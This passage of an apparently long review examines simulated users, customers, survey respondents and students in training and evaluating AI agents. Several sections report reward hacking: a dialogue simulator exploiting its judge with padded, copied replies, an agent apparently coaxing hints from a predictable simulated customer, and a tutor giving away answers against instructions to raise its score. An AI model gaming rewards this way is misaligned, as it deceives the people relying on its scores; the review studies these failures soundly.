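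The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models simulating customers made behaviour errors that helped the agent. Four models that other groups had fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation lowered the agent's success rate instead. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models struggling to follow complicated task instructions, not to greater realism.

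GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-step scale, and its overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

τ-bench's own automatic score avoids such leniency, because it only checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. But participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement may come from faulty tasks that later audits found in this version of τ-bench. A customer may also be pleased with a refund that the company's rules forbid, so the survey cannot serve as the true reward on its own either.

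### Better models, and attempts to build better customers

More capable models do not reliably simulate customers better. In the GPT family, the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But it fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 66.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 59.2 for Claude Opus 4. This is likely because the models are trained to be helpful, and many real customers are unhelpful.

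Even newer models are also too cooperative. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as τ-bench customers, and the agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations. The paper compares this with 63.6% for real people and reports that the agent was GPT-5.5 in every case. However, Zhou and colleagues got exactly 63.6% with GPT-5.2, so part of the difference may come from a better agent.

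The choice of simulator can change which agent looks better. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, GPT-5.5 completed 25.3% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 22.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user. When GPT-5.5 played the user, GPT-5.5 completed 24.0% and Opus 4.8 completed 30.7%. As the user, GPT-5.5 tended to reveal its requirements over more turns, while Opus 4.7 gave several at a time. All four percentages are multiples of 1/75, which suggests that there were 75 tasks and that the reversal may depend on only a few of them.

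Zhou and colleagues tested whether a prompt based on their findings could make a simulator, GPT-5-mini, behave more like a person on 50 tasks. The prompt asked the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back, and show frustration after errors. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11% on the same tasks. But uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the model showed less emotion than before. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The researchers don't rule out prompting, but they conclude that fixing some habits can make others worse.

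Phan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had more success with further training. They fine-tuned a model with 9 billion parameters on human conversations, including some in which users had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 habits of real users, such as changing the requirements midway or not answering a clarifying question. The model scored higher on the τ-bench index than the three much larger models they tested. The agent's success rate differed from its rate with humans by at most 10.3 points when it was tested with this model or the other purpose-built simulators in the comparison, and by at least 14.9 points with every off-the-shelf model. However, the team was evaluating its own simulator, and the four specialised models that Zhou and colleagues tested did poorly.

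The index's behaviour scores compare averages, so a simulator whose customers are all mildly polite can match a population in which some are very polite and others rude. Word lists detect politeness and frustration only roughly. The participants were also only pretending to want to return an air purifier. The researchers had GPT-5 remove conversations in which participants seemed careless, and in a check of 51 conversations it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If the rejected conversations were unusual but genuine, removing them made the human data slightly less varied than it should be.

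### Simulated survey respondents

Social scientists have also asked language models to answer surveys as if they were particular people. According to Imam's *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Argyle and colleagues introduced these "silicon samples" in 2023, and in 2024 Bisbee and colleagues found that they distorted the distribution of opinions and exaggerated effects. Early simulations usually gave the model a short list of characteristics, such as age, gender, race and political views. A *digital twin* instead uses detailed information about one real person and is meant to answer as that person would.

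The best results for individuals come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI voice interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their lives and views. The participants then took part of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, along with a personality test, five economic games for real money and five experiments. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

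On 150 survey questions, guessing at random matched 35% of a person's answers, and always giving the most common answer matched 59.3%. A simulation given only the person's demographic characteristics did only slightly better, at 60.4%. Using an interview with the person raised this to 69.4%, and adding the person's other survey answers raised it to 72.8%. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the best of these simulations reached 92% of that rate. When the researchers removed 80% of each interview at random, accuracy was still 67.1%.

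The simulations did less well on the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation with the most information missed a person's choice by 0.29 on average, while predicting the group's average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. The simulated choices were too close to the ones that would earn the most money, and more information about the person did not change this.

Simulations that are accurate for individuals can still misrepresent the population. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, and the extra information roughly halved seven of them. Four are shown here.

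| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers (people = 1) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects (people = 1) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The simulated Americans were more alike than the real ones, and their politics predicted their other attitudes too well. The simulated people also reacted far too strongly to the experiments. The simulations ranked the five experiments by strength of effect well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects, though five is a small number. An agent choosing among several messages might therefore pick the right one and still badly misjudge whether it is worth sending.

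A larger test of digital twins was less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and invited the same people back for 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or attitudes to hiring by algorithm. The researchers scored each twin's answer by how close it was to the person's own, so an answer one point off on a seven-point scale scored 0.833. On average the twins scored 0.748. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, one with only demographics 0.746, and random answers 0.629.

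The correlation between the simulated twins' answers and those of the people they represented, calculated across people for each outcome, averaged about 0.20. That was higher than the 0.145 from demographics alone, so the extra information helped tell people apart. But the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to the people's own answers. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not help much, and the highest correlation in any version was 0.232.

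The twins also knew more than the people they simulated. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly and reason more carefully. In a classic experiment on default options, where people tend to stay with a preselected choice, the twins showed a strong effect. They didn't replicate the effect in a newly designed experiment on defaults, probably because the model's training data described only the classic one. A simulator's success on famous studies is therefore weak evidence of how it will react to something new.

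A similar cause may explain why Peng and colleagues' results differ from Park and colleagues'. A person's other answers on the General Social Survey are a good guide to the answer being predicted, and participants state that answer outright in their interviews for about one question in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new materials and situations, where a person's past answers are less informative. An agent in training constantly puts simulated people in new situations, so Peng and colleagues' test seems closer to this use. However, it used older models, and Claude Opus 5.5 might do better on the same studies.

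Language models are better at predicting how groups differ. Imam gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the national result for a European survey question and asked how a group, such as one age band, had answered. The two models got the direction right for about 79% to 83% of the 382 differences from the national result that were too large to be sampling noise. A simple statistical model that used each group's usual deviation got 77% right. In a separate test on new questions, only 3% to 4% of the predicted answers would have had to move to another option to match the real distribution. Imam's smaller model matched the Claude models on direction but was less accurate on the new questions. His company sells a product built on that model, so he has little reason to flatter the Claude models.

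These good results depend on starting from real data. In a trial application, Imam asked his model how 1,425 simulated passengers would react to a planned metro closure. Starting from a conventional estimate of how travel time affects demand, the model predicted that 11.8% would change their behaviour. Without that estimate, it predicted about 45%, almost regardless of how long the delay was. The closure has not happened yet, so we can't tell which figure is closer, but the second prediction is hard to believe because it implies that passengers hardly care how long they are delayed.

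### Groups flattened into types

*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared people's answers with those of language models for sixteen groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. The study put nine open-ended questions to 3,200 people and had four models answer as members of the same groups. The models *flattened* the groups, giving a narrower range of answers than real members did. They also *misportrayed* some of them, sounding more like an outsider's idea of the group than like its members. For example, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 answered that its views were rooted more in sounds than in images of the border. On questions about what it is like to have a certain identity, the models' answers for people with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than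 to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons (four models on six measures of similarity).

Wang and colleagues trace misrepresentation to the training text, which rarely records who wrote it. A phrase such as "a blind person" may well appear more often in what sighted people write than in what blind people write. They trace flattening to the training objective, which rewards the model for predicting likely text, but this explanation seems incomplete. A model does best at that objective when it gives every answer its true probability, and random draws from such a model would show the group's full variety. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may matter at least as much. Wang and colleagues found that drawing answers more randomly reduced flattening but did not remove it.

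All four models date from 2023, but flattening still occurs in newer ones. The spread of 0.70 in the table above comes from Claude Opus 5.5, while Park and colleagues mention that the older GPT-4o showed little flattening when it was given only demographics.

Too little variety among simulated people matters most for uncommon reactions. Suppose the number of questions an online shop's customers will tolerate before leaving is normally distributed, with a mean of six and a standard deviation of two. An assistant that asks three questions then loses 6.7% of them. If the simulated customers have the correct mean but only 70% of the standard deviation, the assistant loses 1.6% of them in training, about a quarter of the real rate.

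### Why a larger simulated population may not help

In a large population of simulated people, individual errors cancel out if they are independent. But if one language model plays everyone, its misconceptions will appear in every simulated person to some degree.

For a randomly chosen question, let eᵢ be the error in simulated person i's answer. Suppose that the errors average zero over all questions, that each has variance σ², and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n errors is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

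(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²)/n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Each error can be thought of as a shared part with variance ρσ² and a personal part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks the personal part towards zero and leaves the shared part untouched. Here are the standard deviations of the average error for independent errors and for ρ = 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration:

| Simulated people | Independent errors | ρ = 0.3 |
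|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ |
| 10 | 0.32σ | 0.61σ |
| 1,000 | 0.03σ | 0.55σ |

If simulated people's errors each have standard deviation σ and a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.3, the standard error of their average cannot fall below about 0.55σ, however many are simulated. Averaging n of them is as accurate as averaging 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) people with independent errors, which is about 3.3 people when n is 1,000. Any constant bias in the simulator, such as being too polite on every question, adds to this error.

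The digital twins give an idea of how large the remaining error can be. Across the 164 outcomes, the twins' average answer differed from the people's average by a mean of 0.352 standard deviations of the human answers. Peng and colleagues point out that squaring this gives a variance of about 0.12, close to the 0.1 expected from the average of 10 real people. But 0.12 corresponds to about eight people, and squaring the mean difference understates the mean squared difference. The twins' average was therefore about as accurate as the average of at most about eight people, although the 19 studies had roughly 700 participants each and as many twins.

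Shared error also limits how well a developer can choose between agents. In the earlier example, where a developer picked the best of 100 candidate assistants from noisy scores, the winner was worth about 1.8 when one simulated customer did the scoring. Averaging over 10 customers with ρ = 0.3 raises that to 2.14. Using 1,000 customers instead of 10 adds only 0.06, although perfect scores would give 2.51. Training makes this worse because a trick that exploits the shared error works on the whole simulated population at once. Developers can estimate and subtract some of the shared error if they also collect answers from real people.

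Using several language models reduces shared error only if the models are wrong in different ways. The customer-service results suggest that the models' errors overlap a good deal, since most of the general-purpose models made the agent's work easier than real people did.

### Reward hacking while building a simulator

A developer can train a simulator to be more realistic, but that training can itself lead to reward hacking. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small language model (3 billion parameters) to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. They used DailyDialog, a collection of written conversations about topics such as school, work and leisure, and split it into 76,052 examples.

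In one version of the training, the model wrote 16 candidate replies to each conversation. Another copy of the same small language model judged each candidate against the real reply, awarding up to one point for having the same meaning and up to one for including all the information. The researchers had checked these criteria beforehand. On both, scores from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, had correlations above 0.5 with human ratings, and the small judge's scores agreed fairly well with Opus's. The researchers dropped two other criteria, style and intention, because even Opus's scores agreed poorly with human ratings on them.

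The judge's scores rose steadily to about 1.4 out of 2, and to about 1.8 when the model could write out its reasoning before replying. Meanwhile, the model got worse at predicting people. The average log-probability it gave to the real replies, where a number closer to zero means a better prediction, fell from −3.56 before training to −4.4 after training with the judge, and to −10.2 when the model also wrote out its reasoning.

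A model can imitate people well and still assign a low log-probability to their real replies. For example, a model that always gave the same natural reply would assign almost no probability to all the other natural ones. So Gandhi and colleagues also showed two people 100 conversations for each model and asked them to choose between the model's reply and the real one, without saying which was which. They chose the original model's reply in 36.5% of comparisons and never chose a reply from either of the two models trained with the judge.

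The simulated people's replies had become long and over-accommodating. They repeated details from the conversation, reaffirmed what the other speaker had said, asked needless clarifying questions, copied recent turns word for word, and sometimes listed several alternative replies in brackets. These tricks raise the chance that part of the reply matches what the real person said. When the researchers filtered out some of the simpler ones and added a reward based on length, the model learned others. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but using it as the judge throughout training would have cost too much.

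What worked was to drop the judge and reward the model for giving the real reply a high probability. Ordinary fine-tuning on the conversations does this directly, and it improved the log-probability to −1.72. Reasoning makes it harder, because the probability of a reply y to a conversation x then depends on every line of reasoning z the model might have written. The researchers used a lower bound on that probability:

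log p(y|x) ≥ E_z[log p(y|x, z)].

The right-hand side is the average log-probability of the real reply over the lines of reasoning that the model produces. Training raises this average by making the real reply more likely after a given line of reasoning and by making helpful lines of reasoning more frequent. With this method, the log-probability reached −1.24. A perfect imitation would be preferred to the real reply half of the time. People preferred this method's replies 49.75% of the time, compared with 47.25% for ordinary fine-tuning.

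Reasoning therefore improved the model's imitation under one objective and made it far worse under the other. The successful objective is also harder to exploit, because the model can't raise the probability of a recorded human reply by flattering anyone. But the test covers only one reply at a time, in DailyDialog's short conversations between people. The method also requires a recorded reply, and none exists when a new agent says something to a customer that no one has said before.

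## Assistants trained on simulated users

A simulated user's faults matter for training only if they make the trained assistant worse with real people. To find out whether they do, researchers can train otherwise identical agents with different simulated partners and then pair the agents with people.

Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, ran an early test of this kind with a game based on Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and cook soups together. Agents that had practised with copies of themselves cooperated very well with each other. But when their partner was a neural network that imitated human players, they did significantly worse than agents trained to play with that partner. The pattern was the same but weaker in games with real people. The better agents seemed to benefit from adapting to their partner's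 behaviour. A planning program also did better with a model of its partner, but only when that model was exact.

Training with varied simulated partners may still not prepare an agent for people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained in a cooking game with a pool of simulated partners. The partners worked in different ways, but they all pursued the game's score by making onion soup. When a person fetched only tomatoes, the agent kept adding onions, and the mixed soups were worthless.

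### Four simulated users, one assistant

Suh and colleagues ran the equivalent test for chat assistants. They trained the same small language model (Qwen2.5, with 3 billion parameters) against four simulated users and kept the judges, the scoring instructions and the learning algorithm the same. All four simulators came from one model with 14 billion parameters:

- *Role-playing*: the model follows instructions to act as a user, to be brief and vague, and to make occasional mistakes. It writes every message, including the first.
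- *Role-playing with real openings*: the first message comes from a real WildChat conversation, and the model writes the rest under the same instructions.
- *Role-playing with personas*: as above, but the instructions also vary at random between conversations. Some users are impatient, some make many typing errors, and some wander off the subject.
- *Fine-tuned*: the first message is again real, and a model fine-tuned on the user's side of 268,636 WildChat conversations writes the rest. It has also learned when users tend to stop.

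For each starting point, the assistant held five separate conversations with the simulated user. The algorithm compared each conversation's reward Rᵢ with the others in its group,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group),

and made replies from conversations with a positive Aᵢ more likely. Because only the comparison within a group counts, the researchers gave all five conversations the same persona. Otherwise the assistant would have received credit for drawing a patient user. Each assistant went through roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

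The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Each participant chose a topic and conversed for at least five turns. At every turn, two anonymous assistants replied side by side, the participant picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. The study compared three assistants: the original model, the one trained on the simplest role-playing simulator (the *role-play assistant*), and the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator (the *WildChat assistant*). Ties count as half a win.

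| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play assistant against the original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| WildChat assistant against the original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| WildChat assistant against the role-play assistant | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People thus had no measurable preference for the role-play assistant over the model it started from. The WildChat assistant has a real but modest advantage. The design may understate that advantage slightly, because each assistant often had to continue a conversation that the other had partly written.

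Of the three role-playing simulators, the researchers tested only the simplest with people, and it was also the only simulator that invented its own opening messages. The user study therefore can't show whether unrealistic openings or unrealistic later replies harmed the role-play assistant. WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations, helps separate these two effects. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and three language models that took no part in training check it against a list of about 11 requirements.

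| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real openings alone raised the share of requirements met by 3.0 points, and replacing the role-played later messages with fine-tuned ones added another 4.9. The openings therefore account for a bit over a third of the difference between the role-play assistant and the WildChat assistant. Suh and colleagues conclude that training on role-playing models brings only negligible improvements. That seems too strong for the version with personas, which beat the original model in 61.3% of comparisons here and was never tested with participants. WildBench's conversations come from the same website as the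 fine-tuned simulator's training data, which may favour the WildChat assistant, but the user study doesn't have this bias.

The difference was largest in creative writing, where the WildChat assistant scored 12.9 points higher than the role-play assistant on the share of requirements met. There was no significant difference in mathematics and coding. The quality of a reply in those subjects usually depends on whether the assistant can solve the problem, and training with a more realistic user does little to improve that ability.

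### Exploitation, unfamiliar users or lenient judges

All the assistants in this experiment earned much higher rewards after training, including one that had not improved for people. To see where that assistant's gains came from, Suh and colleagues paired every assistant with every simulator. They also used a held-out simulator, fine-tuned on WildChat conversations from a later period with different assistants. The scores are from the judges used in training, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

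| Simulated user in the test | Original | Trained on role-playing | Trained on real openings | Trained on personas | Trained on fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-playing with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
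| Held-out | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are best compared within a row, because any assistant scores higher with a cooperative user. The original model, for instance, scored 68.5 with the role-playing user and 61.1 with the held-out one.

The role-play assistant gained 20.0 points with its own simulator but only 11.9 with the held-out one, while the WildChat assistant gained about 21 points with both. An assistant that had learned to exploit the role-playing simulator would lose part of its gain with the held-out one. But it should also outscore the WildChat assistant with the role-playing simulator, since the WildChat assistant had no chance to learn the same tricks. In the table, however, the WildChat assistant did as well with that simulator as the assistant trained on it, and slightly better with the other two role-playing simulators than the assistants trained on those.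 This isn't conclusive, because 88 may be near the highest average these judges ever give, in which case a trick and a real improvement could earn the same score.

Suh and colleagues mainly blame distribution shift, meaning that the assistant encounters situations in use that were rare in training. Role-playing users write clear, cooperative messages, so an assistant trained on them gets little practice with people who withhold information or express themselves badly. The turn-by-turn scores support this explanation. In tests with a role-playing user, the score gap between the WildChat assistant and the assistant trained on real openings stayed about the same throughout the conversation. In tests with the fine-tuned user, the gap grew with every turn, as one would expect if each awkward message takes the conversation further from the assistant's training.

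Distribution shift is also consistent with the role-play assistant being about as good as the original model. If training had reinforced behaviour that people dislike, the assistant should have become worse. Most of the training therefore seems to have been wasted rather than harmful.

Distribution shift doesn't explain everything, though. Even with the held-out simulator, the role-play assistant scored 11.9 points more than the original, while people noticed no improvement. The assistant hadn't seen that simulator before, but it had been trained with the same two judges. It may have learned to write what they overrate, which would be a judgement error. Some participants' comments are consistent with this. They liked the role-play assistant's complete drafts and clean structure, but often found it stiff and full of bullet points. Language models used as judges are also known to favour long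 answers.

The missing preference could also be a matter of sample size. The WildChat assistant gained 21.7 points with the held-out simulator and won 58.1% of the comparisons with the original, 8.1 points above an even split. If people's preferences grew in proportion to the judges' scores, a gain of 11.9 points would correspond to

50 + 8.1 × 11.9/21.7 ≈ 54.4%,

which is just inside the confidence interval for the role-play assistant. So the user study can't exclude that its 11.9 points were worth as much, point for point, as the WildChat assistant's. WildBench makes this less likely. There, with other judges, the role-play assistant improved by 2.5 points and the WildChat assistant by 10.4, a ratio of about a quarter instead of a half.

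Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without any simulated user. It wrote one reply to the beginning of a real conversation, and the same two judges scored that reply. This assistant met 61.0% of WildBench's requirements, almost as many as the WildChat assistant and more than all three assistants trained on role-playing users. The judges alone therefore cannot explain why the role-play assistant did so much worse. WildBench suits this method particularly well, since it also asks for a single reply to a real conversation. With the held-out simulator, where the assistant had to manage a whole conversation, it scored 80.9, compared with 82.8 for the WildChat assistant and 76.8 for the one trained on personas. A developer who has recorded conversations but no good simulator might do better to train on single replies than to have a language model play the user.

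The experiment is strong evidence that training with an unrealistic simulated user can be nearly useless, but weak evidence that the assistant exploited that user. To show exploitation, researchers would have to find a behaviour that the simulated user responds to and real people do not.

### Hacking a predictable customer

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, report an experiment that excludes errors by a judge altogether. They trained customer-service agents on tasks like those in τ-bench, with a reward that depends only on the company's database. Let D₀ be the number of database entries that differ from the correct final state at the start of the task, and D the number that differ now. The agent's progress is

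P = 1 − D/D₀,

with a minimum of zero. Each action earns the change in P that it causes, or a fixed penalty if it breaks one of the company's rules. Flattering the customer earns nothing. But the agent still has to find out what the customer wants, so the simulated customer can make the task easier or harder.

The researchers trained two agents with 32 billion parameters, both with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. The only difference was the customer's temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words. At temperature T, the model raises each candidate word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If one word has a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative has 0.4, the model picks the first word 60% of the time at T = 1 and 98% of the time at T = 0.1, because 0.6¹⁰ is about 58 times 0.4¹⁰. The low-temperature customer (T = 0.1) therefore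 responded in nearly the same way each time, while the high-temperature one (T = 1) varied.

The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and earned them sooner. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent trained on the predictable customer kept its high scores to the end. With GPT-4.1, its score rose at first and then fell sharply, with the peak in the retail tasks coming after 600 to 700 training steps. The agent trained on the varied customer held steady or kept improving with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the other agent.

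Zeng and colleagues call this *user-simulator hacking*. They suggest that the agent learned to ask in ways that reliably drew extra hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. This would be a behaviour error, since persuasion can't change the result of the database check. A score that rises and then falls under a different test is also closer to the overoptimisation curves that Gao and colleagues found than anything in the experiment by Suh and colleagues. The difference may be partly due to when training stopped. Suh and colleagues trained for about 300 steps and kept the version from the point where the reward levelled off, so they might have stopped before a decline could begin.

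However, Zeng and colleagues show only curves, with no examples of the hints. The higher training reward is weak evidence of reward hacking, because a predictable customer is easier to learn from even if the agent does nothing improper. The decline with GPT-4.1 is better evidence, but the agent may have adapted so closely to DeepSeek's phrasing that it misunderstood other customers. That would also be overfitting, but not a trick that raises the reward. Random word choice made the agent more robust to GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 is also a simulated customer, so the result may not extend to real customers, who may write very short messages or forget their order number.

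The same caution applies to the main result of *LOGIGEN*, whose agent completed 79.5% of the tasks in τ²-Bench, compared with 40.7% for the model it started from. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer both in training, at a temperature of 1, and in this test. Many of the rival agents in the comparison were tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a forum post that presents its ideas as guesses, suggests that leaving the user out of training could cause a different problem. An agent stuck on a coding task with no simulated user could never earn a reward by reporting that it is stuck, so it would learn to keep trying, by illegitimate means if necessary. Adding users who reward such a report only on short tasks would teach it to give up early or never. The post also argues that simulated users from different suppliers reward different behaviour, and that pressing on regardless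 may be the one habit that works with all of them. Its author admits having no direct evidence of how inconsistent these users are.

### Resemblance and usefulness

The fine-tuned simulator's success in training is puzzling, because the four simulators of this type that Zhou and colleagues tested scored poorly on the User-Sim Index. It seems that a simulated user that resembles people less should be worse to train on.

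The difference in tasks is probably part of the explanation. Suh and colleagues gave their fine-tuned simulator a one-sentence intent and the conversation so far, much like its training data. A simulated customer in τ-bench has to follow a detailed brief that can run to thousands of tokens, including a list of available actions. Suh and colleagues expect their simulator to struggle with this, as Zhou and colleagues thought the specialised models did. A simulated customer who types like a real person but loses track of which flight to book will make the agent fail even if the agent does nothing wrong. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily cause this problem, since Phan and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator did well on the index.

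The features used to compare simulators with real users also matter. Suh and colleagues compared their simulators with real users on nine measures and checked which ones were associated with better assistants. Assistants were broadly better when the simulators came closer to real users in the meaning of their next message, the distribution of message lengths, and knowing when to end the conversation. The role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation, so the assistants trained on them rarely met a user who wanted to stop. Similarity in average word length and the use of capital letters was not associated with better assistants. These patterns are only suggestive, because there were few simulators and all came from related models. But they agree with the principle of Dann and colleagues that a simulator doesn't need to be right about things that don't affect the reward. An index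 that averages many features gives weight to habits such as politeness even if they barely change what the assistant should do.

A third possibility is that variety in the simulated users may matter more for training than a close match to the average person. Zhou and colleagues compared each simulator with people who were all talking to the same agent. During training, however, the agent changes, and the simulated user has to respond sensibly to replies that no recorded assistant ever gave. A need for variety could explain why the WildChat assistant coped well with role-playing users it had never met, while the reverse was not true. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar replies can cause problems for the fine-tuned simulator too. It also tended to repeat its previous message, which they suppressed by having it generate the message again.

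Larger simulators helped only when they had learned from people. The trained assistant met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of WildBench's requirements with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, respectively, though only the step to 32 billion was clearly more than chance. Moving the role-playing simulator with personas to newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters changed the score from 57.7% to 57.5% and 59.2%, and neither change was significant. Presumably, a more capable model writes better messages without writing more like a real user.

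No one has yet tested any of this directly in customer service. Doing so would require fine-tuning a simulator on real customers' conversations, training an agent on that simulator, and testing the agent with people. Suh and colleagues regard the conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected as a first step.

### Tutors trained on simulated students

In tutoring, a simulated student can behave quite plausibly and the training can still go wrong. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to tutor another language model in mathematics. They used 10,000 problems that the simulated student could sometimes solve alone, in 1% to 60% of attempts. After each conversation, the student attempted the problem several times. The tutor's reward was

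r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)·λ.

Here r_sol is the share of the student's attempts that were correct. r_ped is 1 if all the judge models accept the tutoring as sound and 0 if any rejects it, for example because the tutor gave away the solution. A tutor that fails this check loses λ points.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
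| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in nearly nine conversations out of ten, despite instructions not to. Sometimes it stated the answer outright, and sometimes it reduced the problem to a fragment such as "2+3=?". Anyone who saw only the student's success rate would think this tutor was the best one.

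A simple calculation shows what the penalty does. Suppose that a student who has been told the answer always gets it right, and that the judges notice a giveaway with probability q. Giving the answer away then earns 1 − λq on average. Hints that the judges accept earn p, the student's chance of success after those hints. Giving the answer away pays whenever

1 − λq > p.

With λ = 0.75 and judges who notice 80% of giveaways, the left side is 0.4, so the tutor should still give away the answer to any problem on which hints work less than 40% of the time. Those are the hardest problems, where a pupil most needs teaching. A larger λ removes this incentive if the judges are reliable, but also makes the tutor depend more on the judges' idea of good teaching. The measured rates don't fall smoothly as λ rises, so differences between neighbouring rows may be partly due to chance.

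The flaw is in the score, because r_sol measures whether the student can produce this answer now, while tutoring is meant to help the pupil solve other problems later. The simulated student is not obviously at fault, since a real pupil who had just heard the answer would write it down too. Replacing the simulated student with real pupils and keeping the same score would therefore preserve the incentive to give away the answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring learning calls for a delayed test on new problems.

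Their simulated student could not take such a test, because its network stays fixed and the conversation leaves it with nothing new except the transcript. Giving it a new problem with the transcript still in view would at least show whether the tutor had explained a method or only supplied a number. This would not show what a pupil remembers a week later. The researchers have not tried any of their tutors with real students.

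## Public policies and rules optimised on simulated societies

Researchers have also trained agents to set rules for a whole simulated group, rather than deal with one simulated person at a time as a tutor or sales assistant does. These rules include how to share a common fund, how heavily to tax each level of income, and when to close businesses in a pandemic. The reward depends on how people behave under a rule that is new to them and on what the designers count as a good result, so the main dangers are behaviour errors and scoring gaps.

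### Models fitted to the old rules

The economist Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) why a model of people can fail when a government uses it to choose a new policy. Economists fitted equations to past behaviour and used them to predict what would happen under different rules. Lucas objected that such equations summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on the rules people expect. If the rules change, the decisions change too, and even equations that fitted the old data perfectly may be wrong. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique.

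A policy can destroy the pattern it relies on, and the best-known example is inflation and unemployment. In many historical records, unemployment was low when inflation was high. One explanation is that firms mistake a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own products, and hire more people. An optimiser that used a curve fitted to these records to minimise unemployment would choose very high inflation. But once inflation is high every year, firms expect it, no longer mistake it for higher demand, and hire no more than before.

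Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, because no one in the old records expected the new rule. Designers can instead record behaviour under many different rules, so that a new rule differs less from those in the data. Or they can model what people want and let the simulated people work out how to respond to each rule. A team at DeepMind tried both approaches in the same game.

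### Redistribution by simulated vote

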